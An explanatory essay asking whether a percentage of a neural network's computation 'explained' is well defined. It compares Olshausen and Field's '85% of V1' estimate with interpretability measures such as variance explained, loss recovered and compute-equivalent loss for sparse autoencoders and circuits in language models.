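# Whether "fraction of a model's computation explained" is a well-defined quantity

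## What is a percentage of computation explained supposed to measure?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers and connections inside a neural network to learn how it computes its outputs. Their results are usually partial. A team may find the part of a language model that retrieves a fact about Paris, show by interfering with that part that it affects the answer, and still not know how many other parts contribute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, puts this incompleteness first among the limits of mechanistic analysis. People who hear of such a result naturally ask what percentage of the model's computation it explains. Whether that percentage has a definite meaning depends on what a language model computes and on how researchers test an explanation of it.

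### What a language model computes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it produces a probability for every token that could come next. Between the reading and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds, for each token, a long list of numbers, its activation at that layer. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, a layer has two parts. Attention moves and combines information across tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers of one token at a time. Each part adds its output to the running list and leaves what was there in place, so the activation after layer $\ell$ is a sum:

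$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the list that initially represents the token, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the two parts of layer $k$. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Barez and colleagues treat this sum as central to the field because it lets researchers split an activation into contributions from individual components. But the terms can depend on one another, because layer $k$ computes its output from the activation that the earlier layers built.

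The usual score for a model's predictions is its loss. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, the penalty is $-\ln p$ nats, which is 0 when $p = 1$, 0.69 when $p = 1/2$, and 2.30 when $p = 1/10$. The loss is the average penalty per token over a body of text, so a text of two tokens with probabilities $1/2$ and $1/10$ has a loss of 1.50 nats. A lower loss is better, and the same model has different losses on different texts.

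Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which makes single neurons awkward units for an explanation. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or other units in the activations that each represent one concept or property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary of features trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few of its features. The reconstruction error is the difference between the activation and that sum. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to its proposers, carries out one behaviour. Researchers test whether a part matters by ablation, which means overwriting some of the activations with zeros, averages or values from other inputs and seeing how the output changes.

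For a percentage to measure it, an explanation must describe how the network computes its output precisely enough to be tested against the network. In the most common test, researchers run the model on a text up to some layer, use the explanation to calculate what the activation there should be, substitute that for the real activation, and run the remaining layers as usual. The result is a replacement model, in which the explanation's version of some parts replaces the originals. With an SAE, researchers substitute the rebuilt activation, which omits the reconstruction error. With a circuit, they run the parts inside it normally and ablate the rest.

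If the loss and the outputs stay the same, the explanation has kept what the later layers needed on that text. But other text could give a different result, and a second explanation might pass equally well. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers can find a single direction in the activations that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but other structures that also represent refusal may remain unidentified.

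### What a fraction needs

A coverage measure is any rule that takes an explanation and a model and gives a number for how much of the model the explanation covers. Such rules are easy to invent, but it is harder to find one whose number is a fraction of something, as when a translator is 60% of the way through a book. There, the whole is the book, and a page counts once the translator has a finished draft of it. An untouched book scores zero, all pages have equal weight, and the pages finished in each chapter add up to the total for the book. Counting words instead of pages would change the result by a point or two. For a neural network, one would have to justify the choice of whole, the test for counting a part as explained, the zero point, the weights, the assumption that parts add up, and the claim that changing the unit makes little difference.

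A percentage of computation explained requires a definition of the whole and a rule for what counts as explained. The whole could be every activation at every layer, the model's outputs on some body of text, or only whatever makes those outputs better than guessing, and 80% means something different in each case. The rule can't be fidelity alone, because a perfect copy of the model reproduces every activation and output without explaining anything. It must also limit how large or opaque the explanation can be.

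The percentage depends on which baseline counts as 0% explained. Suppose a replacement model's loss is 0.5 nats above the original's. The replacement closes 90% of the gap if the baseline is 5 nats worse than the original, but only 50% if the baseline is 1 nat worse. Replacing activations with zeros, averages or values from other inputs can each give a different baseline. The percentage also depends on how much weight each input gets. If an explanation completely misses a behaviour that one prompt in a thousand calls for, an average over ordinary prompts barely changes, even if that behaviour was the reason for the study.

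Percentages for different parts of the computation should add up, so if one explanation covers 30% and another covers a different 20%, together they should cover 50%. Finally, the percentage should not depend on choices that have nothing to do with how much anyone understands, such as the random seed of a training run or the width of the time bins in a recording.

A well-defined fraction needs a stated whole, a rule for what counts, a zero point, a weighting of inputs, parts that add up, and a value that stays stable under arbitrary choices. A measure that fails some of these tests may still be useful for ranking two explanations of the same model under the same conditions, but its number is then a score and shouldn't be called a share of the computation.

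### The 85% of V1

Neuroscientists have tried to estimate such a percentage for the primary visual cortex (V1), which receives signals from the eyes through a relay, the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN). By the early 2000s the field had a fairly settled standard model of V1 neurons. In that model, a neuron takes a weighted sum of image brightness over a patch of space and a short stretch of time. The weights are its receptive field. The activity of neighbouring neurons rescales the sum, and a simple nonlinear function turns it into a firing rate.

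In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Bruno Olshausen and D. J. Field estimated how much of V1's function this picture left out. They multiplied the share of V1 neurons that experiments had characterised by the share of those neurons' response variance that models predicted under natural viewing. Olshausen's *Publications* lists an earlier version of the paper, a book chapter titled "What is the other 85% of V1 doing".

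Olshausen explains the first factor, about 40%, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a set of slides from 2004. Recordings miss 5 to 10% of neurons because their electrical signals are small, another 5 to 10% because they seem unresponsive, and 50 to 60% because they fire too rarely. These figures sum to 60 to 80%, and Olshausen, allowing for some overlap, calls 40% a "generous estimate" of what remains.

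Nobody had counted the silent neurons, so the case for them was indirect. Olshausen makes it in his section of a 2005 review by Carandini, Demb and colleagues, *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* Studies of the brain's energy use imply an average rate of about one spike per second in primate cortex, but many published recordings show much higher rates, even for background activity. Experimenters who search for cells with a microelectrode presumably find the more active ones. The share they miss depends on how firing rates are distributed. Olshausen's slides assume an exponential distribution, so the share of neurons below a threshold $t$ is $1 - e^{-t/m}$, where $m$ is the mean rate. A threshold of 0.9 spikes per second misses 59% of neurons if the mean is 1, and 20% if the mean is 4, the other value Olshausen plots.

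For the second factor, Olshausen's section takes 30 to 40% of response variance, from experiments by David and colleagues in which V1 neurons responded to natural scenes. The product is then

$$0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16,$$

which leaves 84 to 88% unexplained, or about 85%.

The estimate has a natural zero, because variance explained is zero for a model that predicts a neuron's average response whatever the image. It also does better than most on the weighting of inputs, because it concerns natural scenes rather than laboratory spots and gratings. The choice of inputs matters a great deal. In the same review, Jonathan Demb describes a model that captured 81% of the variance in a retinal cell's response to random flicker at one fixed contrast, and warns that performance would degrade quickly if almost any aspect of the stimulus changed. But "natural scenes"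 doesn't specify how often each input should occur, and the review found no agreement on a common set for V1.

The estimate rightly included neurons that nobody had recorded, since a figure for recorded cells alone would have overstated how much the field understood. But Olshausen's 30 to 40% isn't labeled as a share of either total variance or explainable variance, which is the total minus noise. The distinction matters because a neuron responds differently to the same image on different occasions, and no model of the image can predict that noise. Jack Gallant's section of the review separates the two, and reports that one model predicted about 20% of the total variance in V1 and that a later, different model predicted about 40% of the explainable variance.

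The gap between the two wholes can be very large. In a later dataset of 202 V1 neurons, *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* put the explainable share at 31% of the total on average, estimating the noise from repeated showings of the same images. A perfect model of those neurons would score 31% on total variance. Multiply by 0.4 and V1 would look 88% unexplained, with nothing left to learn about any recorded cell. (Averaging responses over repeats removes some of the noise and raises the ceiling, so this figure does not carry over directly to the 2005 data.)

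The rule for what counts as explained is even weaker. "Characterised" in the first factor means roughly that experimenters' methods would have reached the neuron, while "explained" in the second means that a fitted model predicted its responses. Predictive accuracy can understate or overstate how well the neurons are understood. Carandini and colleagues pointed out that nobody seemed to have built a V1 model with many of the known dynamic nonlinearities and tested it on complex video, so the second factor measured the models fitted by then, which captured less than researchers knew. Conversely, a large neural network can predict V1 responses well while being nearly as hard to understand as the cortex. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) addresses this problem with much smaller networks that match the large ones and explain 71% of the variance in responses from mouse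 and monkey V1.

Multiplying the factors scores every unrecorded neuron as zero, as if the standard model were certain to fail on it, although nobody had checked. The shares of variance also cannot simply be added. One result on Olshausen's slides attributes 80% of a single V1 neuron's response variance to ongoing activity in the surrounding population. Adding the 30 to 40% attributed to the receptive field gives at least 110%. The figures come from different experiments, but the more likely explanation is that the two sources overlap, because neighbouring neurons respond to much of the same image.

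As for stability, the result moves by tens of points under choices that the estimate does not settle:

| Choice | Neurons characterised | Variance predicted | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original factors | 40% | 30–40% | 84–88% |
| Highest figures for missed neurons, no overlap | 20% | 30–40% | 92–94% |
| Gallant's figure for total variance | 40% | 20% | 92% |
| Unrecorded neurons behave like recorded ones | 100% | 30–40% | 60–70% |
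| The 2025 minimodels, with the old first factor | 40% | 71% | 72% |

The last row reflects progress as well as choice, and the progress is hard to interpret because the original definition allows two readings of "characterised". A survey of mouse visual cortex by the Allen Institute for Brain Science, reported by Technology Networks as *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*, found that the kind of cell described in earlier studies made up a very small fraction of the total. If "characterised" means "fits the textbook description", the first factor falls to about a tenth, and multiplying it by 71% gives 7%, lower than in 2005. If it means "within reach of modern recordings", the first factor has presumably risen.

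More than half of V1 is unexplained in every row of the table, so all these choices support Olshausen and Field's main claim, that the standard model was far from complete. The 85% figure, however, depends on which choices are made.

### Five candidates for a language model

Some of these problems disappear when researchers study a language model. They can record every activation, so no neurons are missing, and they can rerun the same input with essentially no noise. They can also substitute their explanation for the computation it describes, which nobody could do in V1. They still have to specify what the explanation should preserve, over which inputs and against which baseline, and five measures differ on these points.

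Variance explained, the second factor in the V1 estimate, is the share of the variation in activations that the explanation reproduces. Loss recovered places the replacement model's loss on a scale where a baseline's loss is 0% and the original model's is 100%. Behavioural agreement is how often, or how closely, the replacement model's outputs match the original's. Description length is the number of bits needed to state both the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained, so the explanation's own length counts against it. The last measure uses compact proofs, which establish a bound on the model's performance with less computation than running the model on every input. The shorter the proof and the tighter the bound, the more the explanation behind the proof has captured.

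## How much of the network's internal activity does the explanation reproduce?

Variance explained compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary in the first place. Over a set of tokens,

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert a_i - \hat{a}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert a_i - \bar{a} \rVert^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation for token $i$ at the chosen layer, $\hat{a}_i$ is the explanation's version of it, and $\bar{a}$ is the mean activation over all the tokens. $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is the squared length of $v$, which is the sum of the squares of its entries. If the squared distances from the mean total 100 and the squared errors total 20, variance explained is 80%. Many papers call this quantity $R^2$. It applies to anything an explanation rebuilds, including the MLP outputs that a cross-layer transcoder (a trained substitute for a model's MLP layers) approximates.

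As with the V1 neurons, always giving the mean scores 0%, and doing worse than that scores below 0%. The score is a share of the variation at one layer on one body of text. The weighting is a little odd, because tokens count in proportion to their squared distance from the mean. If 999 tokens each lie at a squared distance of 1 and one unusual token lies at 999, an explanation that reproduces only the unusual token and gives the mean for the rest scores 50%.

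### Large directions and useful directions

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, one along direction A and one along direction B, which vary independently around zero. The number along A has variance 99 and the number along B has variance 1, so the average squared distance from the mean is 100. The later layers compute the output from B alone.

An explanation that reproduces A and replaces B with its mean has an average squared error of 1, so it scores $1 - 1/100 = 99\%$. But the later layers of the replacement model then receive the same value of B for every input, so the model always produces the same output. An explanation that reproduces B and replaces A with its mean scores $1 - 99/100 = 1\%$, yet the replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly.

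Variance explained weights each direction by its variance, but a direction's effect on behaviour depends on how strongly the later layers respond to it. If $\delta$ is a small reconstruction error, the loss changes by about $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as the activation moves in each direction. In the example, $g$ is zero along A, but variance explained does not take $g$ into account.

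The 1% for direction B is also partly a matter of units. Multiply B by 10, and divide by 10 the weights with which the later layers read it. The network gives exactly the same outputs as before, but B now has variance 100 and accounts for 100/199 of the total, or 50%. A programmer could do this to a real network wherever its neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. (Transformers rescale the running list before each layer reads it, which blocks the simplest version of the trick there.)

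Some real layers are almost as lopsided as the example. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* describes SAEs trained on Pythia, a family of open language models. At a middle layer of the 410-million-parameter model, an SAE with 8 active features per token explained 96% of the variance, but replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by about 76%. At a middle layer of the 70-million-parameter model, an SAE with 8 active features explained 81%, and the loss rose by 66%.

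The larger model got the higher score because its activations varied so much more. Its squared error per token was 161, against 44 for the smaller model, but its total variation was 4,131 against 227:

$$1 - \frac{161}{4131} = 0.96 \qquad\qquad 1 - \frac{44}{227} = 0.81$$

The log also records the participation ratio, which measures how concentrated the variance was. If $p_j$ is the share of variance along direction $j$, the ratio is $1/\sum_j p_j^2$, which equals 1 when a single direction has all the variance. The ratio is 1.02 for the two-direction example and was 1.18 for the middle layer of the larger model. For that layer, $\sum_j p_j^2 = 0.85$, so the largest share is between 0.85 and its square root, 0.92. An explanation that reproduced only that direction would have scored at least 85%.

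These are one person's pilot results, with a single training run per setting and SAEs trained on too little data. Training the smaller model's SAE on 50 million tokens instead of 10 million halved the rise in loss, from 66% to 33%, but raised variance explained only from 81% to 86%. In a similar check with 32 active features per token and ten times the data, the larger model did slightly better on loss, so the log is weak evidence that large models do worse. It is better evidence that a difference of a few points in variance explained can accompany a large difference in performance.

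### Errors of equal size

*SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) compares the effects of different errors of the same size, using GPT-2 small and 2 million tokens of text. Gurnee replaced each activation with the SAE's reconstruction in one run, and in another with a random point at the same distance from the real activation. Both substitutes therefore have the same squared error and the same variance explained. Gurnee then measured how much each one changed the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

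For SAEs trained on the running list of activations, the SAE's version moved the probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as far as the random point did, depending on the layer. The ratio stayed above two when Gurnee changed the activation of only a single token, so errors accumulating over a text don't fully explain the gap. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The effect also varied widely between tokens, with many SAE substitutions doing about as much damage as random ones and many doing far more.

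Gurnee took this as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors, but some commenters on the post doubted that random noise was a fair comparison. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random error is nearly perpendicular to every direction that later layers read, so it barely changes what they read. An SAE's error is more likely to lie along those directions. One commenter argued that the gap might count in favour of SAEs, since an SAE that found the right features but got their strengths slightly wrong would produce errors that are harmful in this way.

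Later work mostly resolved this puzzle. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, in which the effect disappeared when a different kind of perturbation replaced the random baseline. The original result is therefore now only weak evidence against SAEs, but it is still a problem for variance explained. If SAE errors are about as harmful as appropriate comparison errors, and both are several times as harmful as random noise of the same size, then the size of an error is a poor predictor of the damage it does.

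Some of the missing variance may come from the SAE rather than the network. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the SAE's error vector and more than 90% of its norm. To account for the rest, the paper proposes that SAEs may also introduce errors. If so, it would be a mistake to count all of the unexplained 10% or 20% as computation that nobody has understood yet.

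### Less than a tenth of the variance

Researchers at Anthropic have since measured the variance of a part of the activations that has large effects on reasoning. For each token in the vocabulary, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) computes a direction that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. An activation's J-space component is the part that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can rebuild. In the layers the researchers examined, this component accounted for at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would capture.

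In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They had already extracted a vector for each concept and split it into a J-space component, which held a median of 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. Swapping the chosen item for another along the J-space component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping along the remainder did so in 5%.

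Another experiment used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The J-space component held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance of the vector for the intermediate concept (here, the spider). Swapping that component changed the answer to fit the new concept in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, the 28% fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

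In the naming experiment, the researchers rescaled both kinds of change to the same length, so the result compares the effects of equal-sized changes, as Gurnee's experiment did. At their natural sizes, the remainder of a concept vector is nearly four times as long as the J-space component, but this probably doesn't make up for its weaker effect, at least on what the model can report. When the researchers injected a concept and asked the model whether it had noticed one, the remainder seldom produced a correct report, even at several times the strength.

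The J-space is thus a fair match for direction B, but the other 90% of the variance is very unlike direction A, because it supports much of the model's ordinary behaviour. With the strongest J-space contents removed, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, though its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. The 10% figure also depends on how many directions the researchers allow at once, a limit they call somewhat arbitrary. The full set of directions may span the whole activation space, so without a limit the J-space could account for nearly all the variance.

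Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the result as "less than a tenth of the overall activity". That is reasonable if "activity" means the size of the numbers inside the network. It doesn't measure the share of what the model does, because a complete explanation of the J-space would cover much more than a tenth of the model's multi-step reasoning and much less than a tenth of its grammar.

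### High scores on networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights can't predict text, so it contains no learned computation to explain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used such networks to test what the usual SAE scores depend on. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each token. They also used the models as they were before training.

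As a control, they ran the trained models on fresh noise in place of each embedding, so a word had a different input vector each time it appeared. Variance explained was often far lower for this control than for the other models. The randomised models were broadly closer to the trained ones than to the control. The same was true of the auto-interpretability score. To compute that score, a language model writes a description of a feature and then uses the description to pick out the tokens on which the feature is active.

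Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why an SAE can score well on a random network, and found some support for both in small artificial examples. Text is already sparse, in that only a few of the many possible concepts occur at any point, and random layers may preserve that structure. Random layers may also create sparse structure of their own. In either case the SAE does reproduce the random network's activations, so the score is accurate. But much of a score can come from the text and the architecture rather than from what a network learned in training.

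In randomised models, features at every depth tended to be active on one token or a few specific tokens. In trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. Neither variance explained nor the auto-interpretability score reflected this difference in the kind of feature.

Other experiments have distinguished trained from random networks more successfully. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found that auto-interpretability scores separated the two well in one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for small randomised models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. These results concern the meaning of the features, so they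 don't establish whether variance explained can distinguish a trained model from a random one. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models on one dataset, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from a trained network.

They recommend comparing every score with that of a randomised model. One could go further and treat the random network's score as zero, so that only the excess counts as explained. But the corrected percentage would then depend on which random network the researchers chose. Untrained models resembled the trained ones less than models with matched noise did, possibly because the untrained weights had a different scale.

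Even on a trained network, two SAEs can have nearly the same reconstruction error and contain different features. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their random training seed, on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. After about 20 passes through the data, reconstruction error had stopped improving and was stable across seeds. At that stage the features of two SAEs matched no better than those of random dictionaries, and the match kept improving for more than 1,000 passes.

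### What the score is good for

Variance explained is easy to calculate because it needs only stored activations and the explanation's reconstructions of them. Researchers don't have to run the later layers, choose a task or decide what a correct answer is. They can therefore also use it where performance-based measures are uninformative. Heap and colleagues note that comparing losses is meaningless for a randomised model, because its predictions are very poor with or without the SAE.

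This measure also helps show where an explanation fails, because the squared error is a sum over tokens that researchers can break down by layer, position or type of text. An SAE that explains 95% of the variance on news articles and 60% on computer code is evidently missing something about code. Such weak spots seem to persist across SAE sizes and layers. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that large SAEs mostly reconstruct poorly in the same contexts as small ones, and Gurnee found that tokens with unusually harmful errors at one layer tended to have them at other layers too.

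A score of exactly 100% would guarantee that the replacement model behaves like the original, because the later layers would receive identical numbers. However, a list of the model's own neurons also scores 100%, without explaining anything. At 99%, the missing 1% could still change the model's behavior, so researchers have to test the replacement model's predictions to find out whether it does.

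## How much of the model's performance survives when the explanation replaces part of it?

Loss recovered rates an explanation by how well the replacement model predicts text. Researchers measure three losses on the same text: the original model's, the replacement model's, and a baseline's, for which they overwrite the same activations with something uninformative. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{replacement}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

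Suppose the original model has a loss of 2 nats, the replacement model has a loss of 3, and setting the activations to zero gives a loss of 13. Zeroing the activations adds 11 nats of loss, and the replacement recovers 10 of them, so the explanation scores 10/11, or 91%. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a geometric mean probability of $e^{-2}$, or 14%, for the correct next token, and a loss of 3 nats corresponds to 5%. An explanation can therefore score 91% even though the replacement model typically gives the correct token only about a third of the probability that the original gave it.

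### One explanation, five scores

The 91% depends heavily on the 13. If the model and the explanation stay the same and only the baseline changes, the score can be almost anything:

| Baseline loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10/11 | 91% |
| 7 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 5 | 2/3 | 67% |
| 3.2 | 0.2/1.2 | 17% |
| 2.8 | −0.2/0.8 | −25% |

A baseline of 13 is realistic for zero ablation, and the other four are hypothetical. The score also equals 1 minus the ratio of the explanation's rise in loss to the baseline's. The explanation raises the loss by 1 nat in every row. In the last row the baseline raises it by less than that, so the score is negative.

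Differences this large occur within a single real model. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports zero-ablation losses for Gemma-7B, whose normal loss was 2.54 nats. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 raised the loss to 30.36, while zeroing only that layer's MLP output raised it to 2.59. An explanation that raises the loss by 0.1 nats would score 99.6% against the first baseline and −121% against the second.

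A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}000$, or 10.8 nats, so a loss of 13 or 30 nats is worse than guessing uniformly. Zeroing the running list gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training, which can lead to confident wrong predictions. In the worked example, a replacement model that guessed uniformly would still score 20%, because it would avoid those confident errors.

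### Zeros, averages and other inputs

Zero ablation is simple, needs no choice of text, and is still used. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, reports zero-ablation scores. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also used it, but they consider mean ablation, which substitutes the average activation, easier to justify. An SAE with no active features can only output one fixed list of numbers, and the best fixed list for reconstruction is the average. Such an SAE should score about zero because it has found no features. It does so against a mean-ablation baseline, but it gets a positive score against a zero-ablation baseline.

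A third option is resampling, which replaces the activation with one from a randomly chosen other input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for it over zero and mean ablation for testing whether a component matters. Suppose one number in an activation is always +1 or −1, equally often. Zero ablation and mean ablation both set it to 0, a value the later layers have never received, so any change in the loss could come from the unusual value. Resampling keeps the number at +1 or −1 and removes only its connection to the current text. It can also hurt performance more than mean ablation does, because the later layers receive specific information about the wrong text.

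A score above 100% occurs when the replacement model predicts better than the original, so it can't be a fraction of the computation explained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found such scores for an attention output at layer 27 of Gemma-7B. The SAE's training text differed from Gemma's, and even mean ablation lowered the loss at this point in the network. A similar thing can happen with circuits. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that a circuit's faithfulness score can exceed 1 when the neurons outside it, which the test ablates, were on balance suppressing the behaviour.

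Loss recovered can still rank explanations of the same part of the same model, because changing the baseline in that case only relabels the axis of a graph, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out. They suggest comparing SAEs on different parts of a model by reporting the raw rise in loss, in nats.

### Converting loss into training compute

The raw rise in loss needs no baseline, but the same rise can mean different things in different models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the effect of SAEs on nine models. Loss rises by 0.08 nats in both GPT-2, from 3.96, and Gemma-2-9B, from 2.88.

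The stronger model has arguably lost more. Learning common patterns, such as which words are frequent and which usually follow each other, lowers a model's loss quickly. Much of what distinguishes a strong model from a weak one matters for fewer tokens, so even a large amount of it lowers the average loss only a little. An explanation could miss most of that and raise the loss by only a few tenths of a nat. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) similarly notes that, in training, reducing the loss from 10 to 9 takes much less data and compute than reducing it from 3 to 2.

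*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) therefore proposes measuring the training compute needed to reach the replacement model's loss, as a share of the original model's training compute. Substituting the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 gave a loss corresponding to 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered with a zero-ablation baseline.

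These two figures are compatible. In the nine cases that Rajamanoharan and colleagues list for Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B, zeroing the running list raised the loss by 8 to 28 nats. If the rise for GPT-4 was in that range, the missing 1.8% is about 0.15 to 0.5 nats, which could plausibly match the effect of cutting a strong model's compute by 90%.

To convert loss into compute, researchers need a scaling curve that relates the two, and they don't all use the same kind. *Beyond Data Filtering* fits $L = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, where $C$ is compute and the loss falls towards zero as compute grows. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) fits $L = E + KC^{-\gamma}$, where the loss never falls below a floor $E$, however much compute one spends. For the example, in which the loss rises from 2 to 3, the equivalent shares of compute are

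$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{1/\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{2-E}{3-E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $K$ cancel, but the others matter a great deal. With round numbers chosen for illustration, the answers are:

| Curve | Constants | Equivalent share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | $\beta = 0.05$ | 1/3,300 |
| Floor at 1.6 nats | $\gamma = 0.15$ | 1/4,200 |
| Floor at 1.7 nats | $\gamma = 0.15$ | 1/18,000 |
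| Floor at 1.8 nats | $\gamma = 0.15$ | 1/150,000 |

Every row gives less than 0.1% of the compute for an explanation that scored 91% on loss recovered. But the rows differ by a factor of almost 50, and moving the floor by a tenth of a nat can change the estimate ninefold. The floor also depends on the text and how it is divided into tokens, so researchers can't simply reuse one from someone else's fit.

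On the first curve, cutting the loss from 10 to 9 takes about 8 times the compute, while cutting it from 3 to 2 takes 3,300 times. This is consistent with the argument about strong models but isn't independent evidence for it, because on any curve of this shape, each further nat takes a larger multiple of compute. The curve shows only that the last nat took a lot of compute to learn. It doesn't show whether the explanation misses a correspondingly large part of what the model computes.

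### How much weight the compute figure can bear

The curve is hard to fit in practice. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* uses such a curve to measure the damage from repeated training data, and finds that a 2 to 4% rise in loss is equivalent to losing about 19 to 33% of the compute. The fit has three unknown constants and only six data points, which the paper describes as the boundary of identifiability. The 33% estimate held up when individual points were removed, partly because the run was about 0.65 nats above the floor. In the example above, the original model is only 0.2 to 0.4 nats above the floor, so the conversion is much more fragile.

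The same replacement model could also have a different compute share depending on the subject of the text. *Beyond Data Filtering*, for example, fits separate curves for biology and for general knowledge, using four models with 34 to 254 million parameters.

Researchers who have the original model's training history can avoid fitting a curve. They find the point in training when the original had the same loss as the replacement model, and report how much of the training was complete by then. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* for a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Their explanation divides the model's weights, rather than its activations, into 38,912 simple pieces, of which about 10,000 do anything. A second network estimates each piece's importance for each token, from 0 to 1. On average, 205 pieces per token have an importance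 above zero.

Bushnaq and colleagues report several scores because there are several ways to treat the pieces that a token doesn't need. The original model's loss was 2.71. The last column is not theirs, and gives the loss recovered if zero ablation had produced a loss of 13:

| Treatment of the pieces | Loss | Share of training compute | Loss recovered (hypothetical baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
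| Keep all at full strength | 2.72 | 82% | 99.9% |
| Weaken unneeded pieces by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% | 99% |
| Remove pieces with zero importance | 2.94 | 12% | 98% |
| Keep only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% | 97% |

The 82% is the least informative of these as a measure of explanation. With all the pieces at full strength, the replacement is nearly the original set of weights, and the result doesn't depend on any claim about which pieces matter for which token. Removing the pieces that supposedly don't matter tests those claims, and the figure drops to 12% or less. The measure is also very sensitive near the top, where a rise of about 0.01 nats in loss is equivalent to an 18% reduction in compute, because the loss falls slowly late in training.

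An explanation with a low compute share can still be useful. Researchers often want an SAE to find a feature for something specific, such as a language or a sentiment, and never intend to run the replacement model. The feature may be accurate even if GPT-4 loses much of its performance when the SAE replaces part of it. Gao and colleagues tested this use separately, by checking whether single SAE features could predict the labels in 61 classification datasets. But a 10% compute share is weak evidence that an SAE's features cover most of what a model computes, and the SAE may lack a feature that researchers need.

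Both scales also count features that nobody understands, since the test uses only the features' numerical values. To address this in GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues described each feature by the short token patterns that activate it, used those descriptions to predict the feature's value, and ran the model on the resulting reconstruction. The descriptions preserved more of the model's performance than an account based only on pairs of adjacent tokens. This test is closer to measuring how much people have explained, although token patterns can describe only fairly simple features.

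### One layer or all of them

In the GPT-4 test, the SAE replaces the activations at a single layer. A good score doesn't mean that anyone has explained how earlier layers produced those activations or how later layers use them.

Replacing every layer at once is usually a harder test than replacing one. The explanation of layer 2 receives the output of the explanation of layer 1, including its errors, and may be inaccurate on inputs unlike its training data. Good scores for individual layers therefore don't guarantee a good score for all of them together. Single-layer tests can also make a component look less important than it is. In the five layers of Pythia-2.8B that Rajamanoharan and colleagues list, zeroing one MLP's output raised the loss by only 0.04 to 0.13 nats. Other layers may make up for part of what the missing MLP contributed, but they can't do this if their own MLPs are missing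 too.

Bushnaq and colleagues rely on this distinction when they compare their results with the GPT-4 figure. Their 8 to 27% comes from decomposing the whole model, except the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back, whereas the 10% for GPT-4 comes from replacing one layer. They warn that the comparison also assumes the two original models used their training compute with similar efficiency. Their model is also far smaller than GPT-4, so an explanation presumably has much less to miss.

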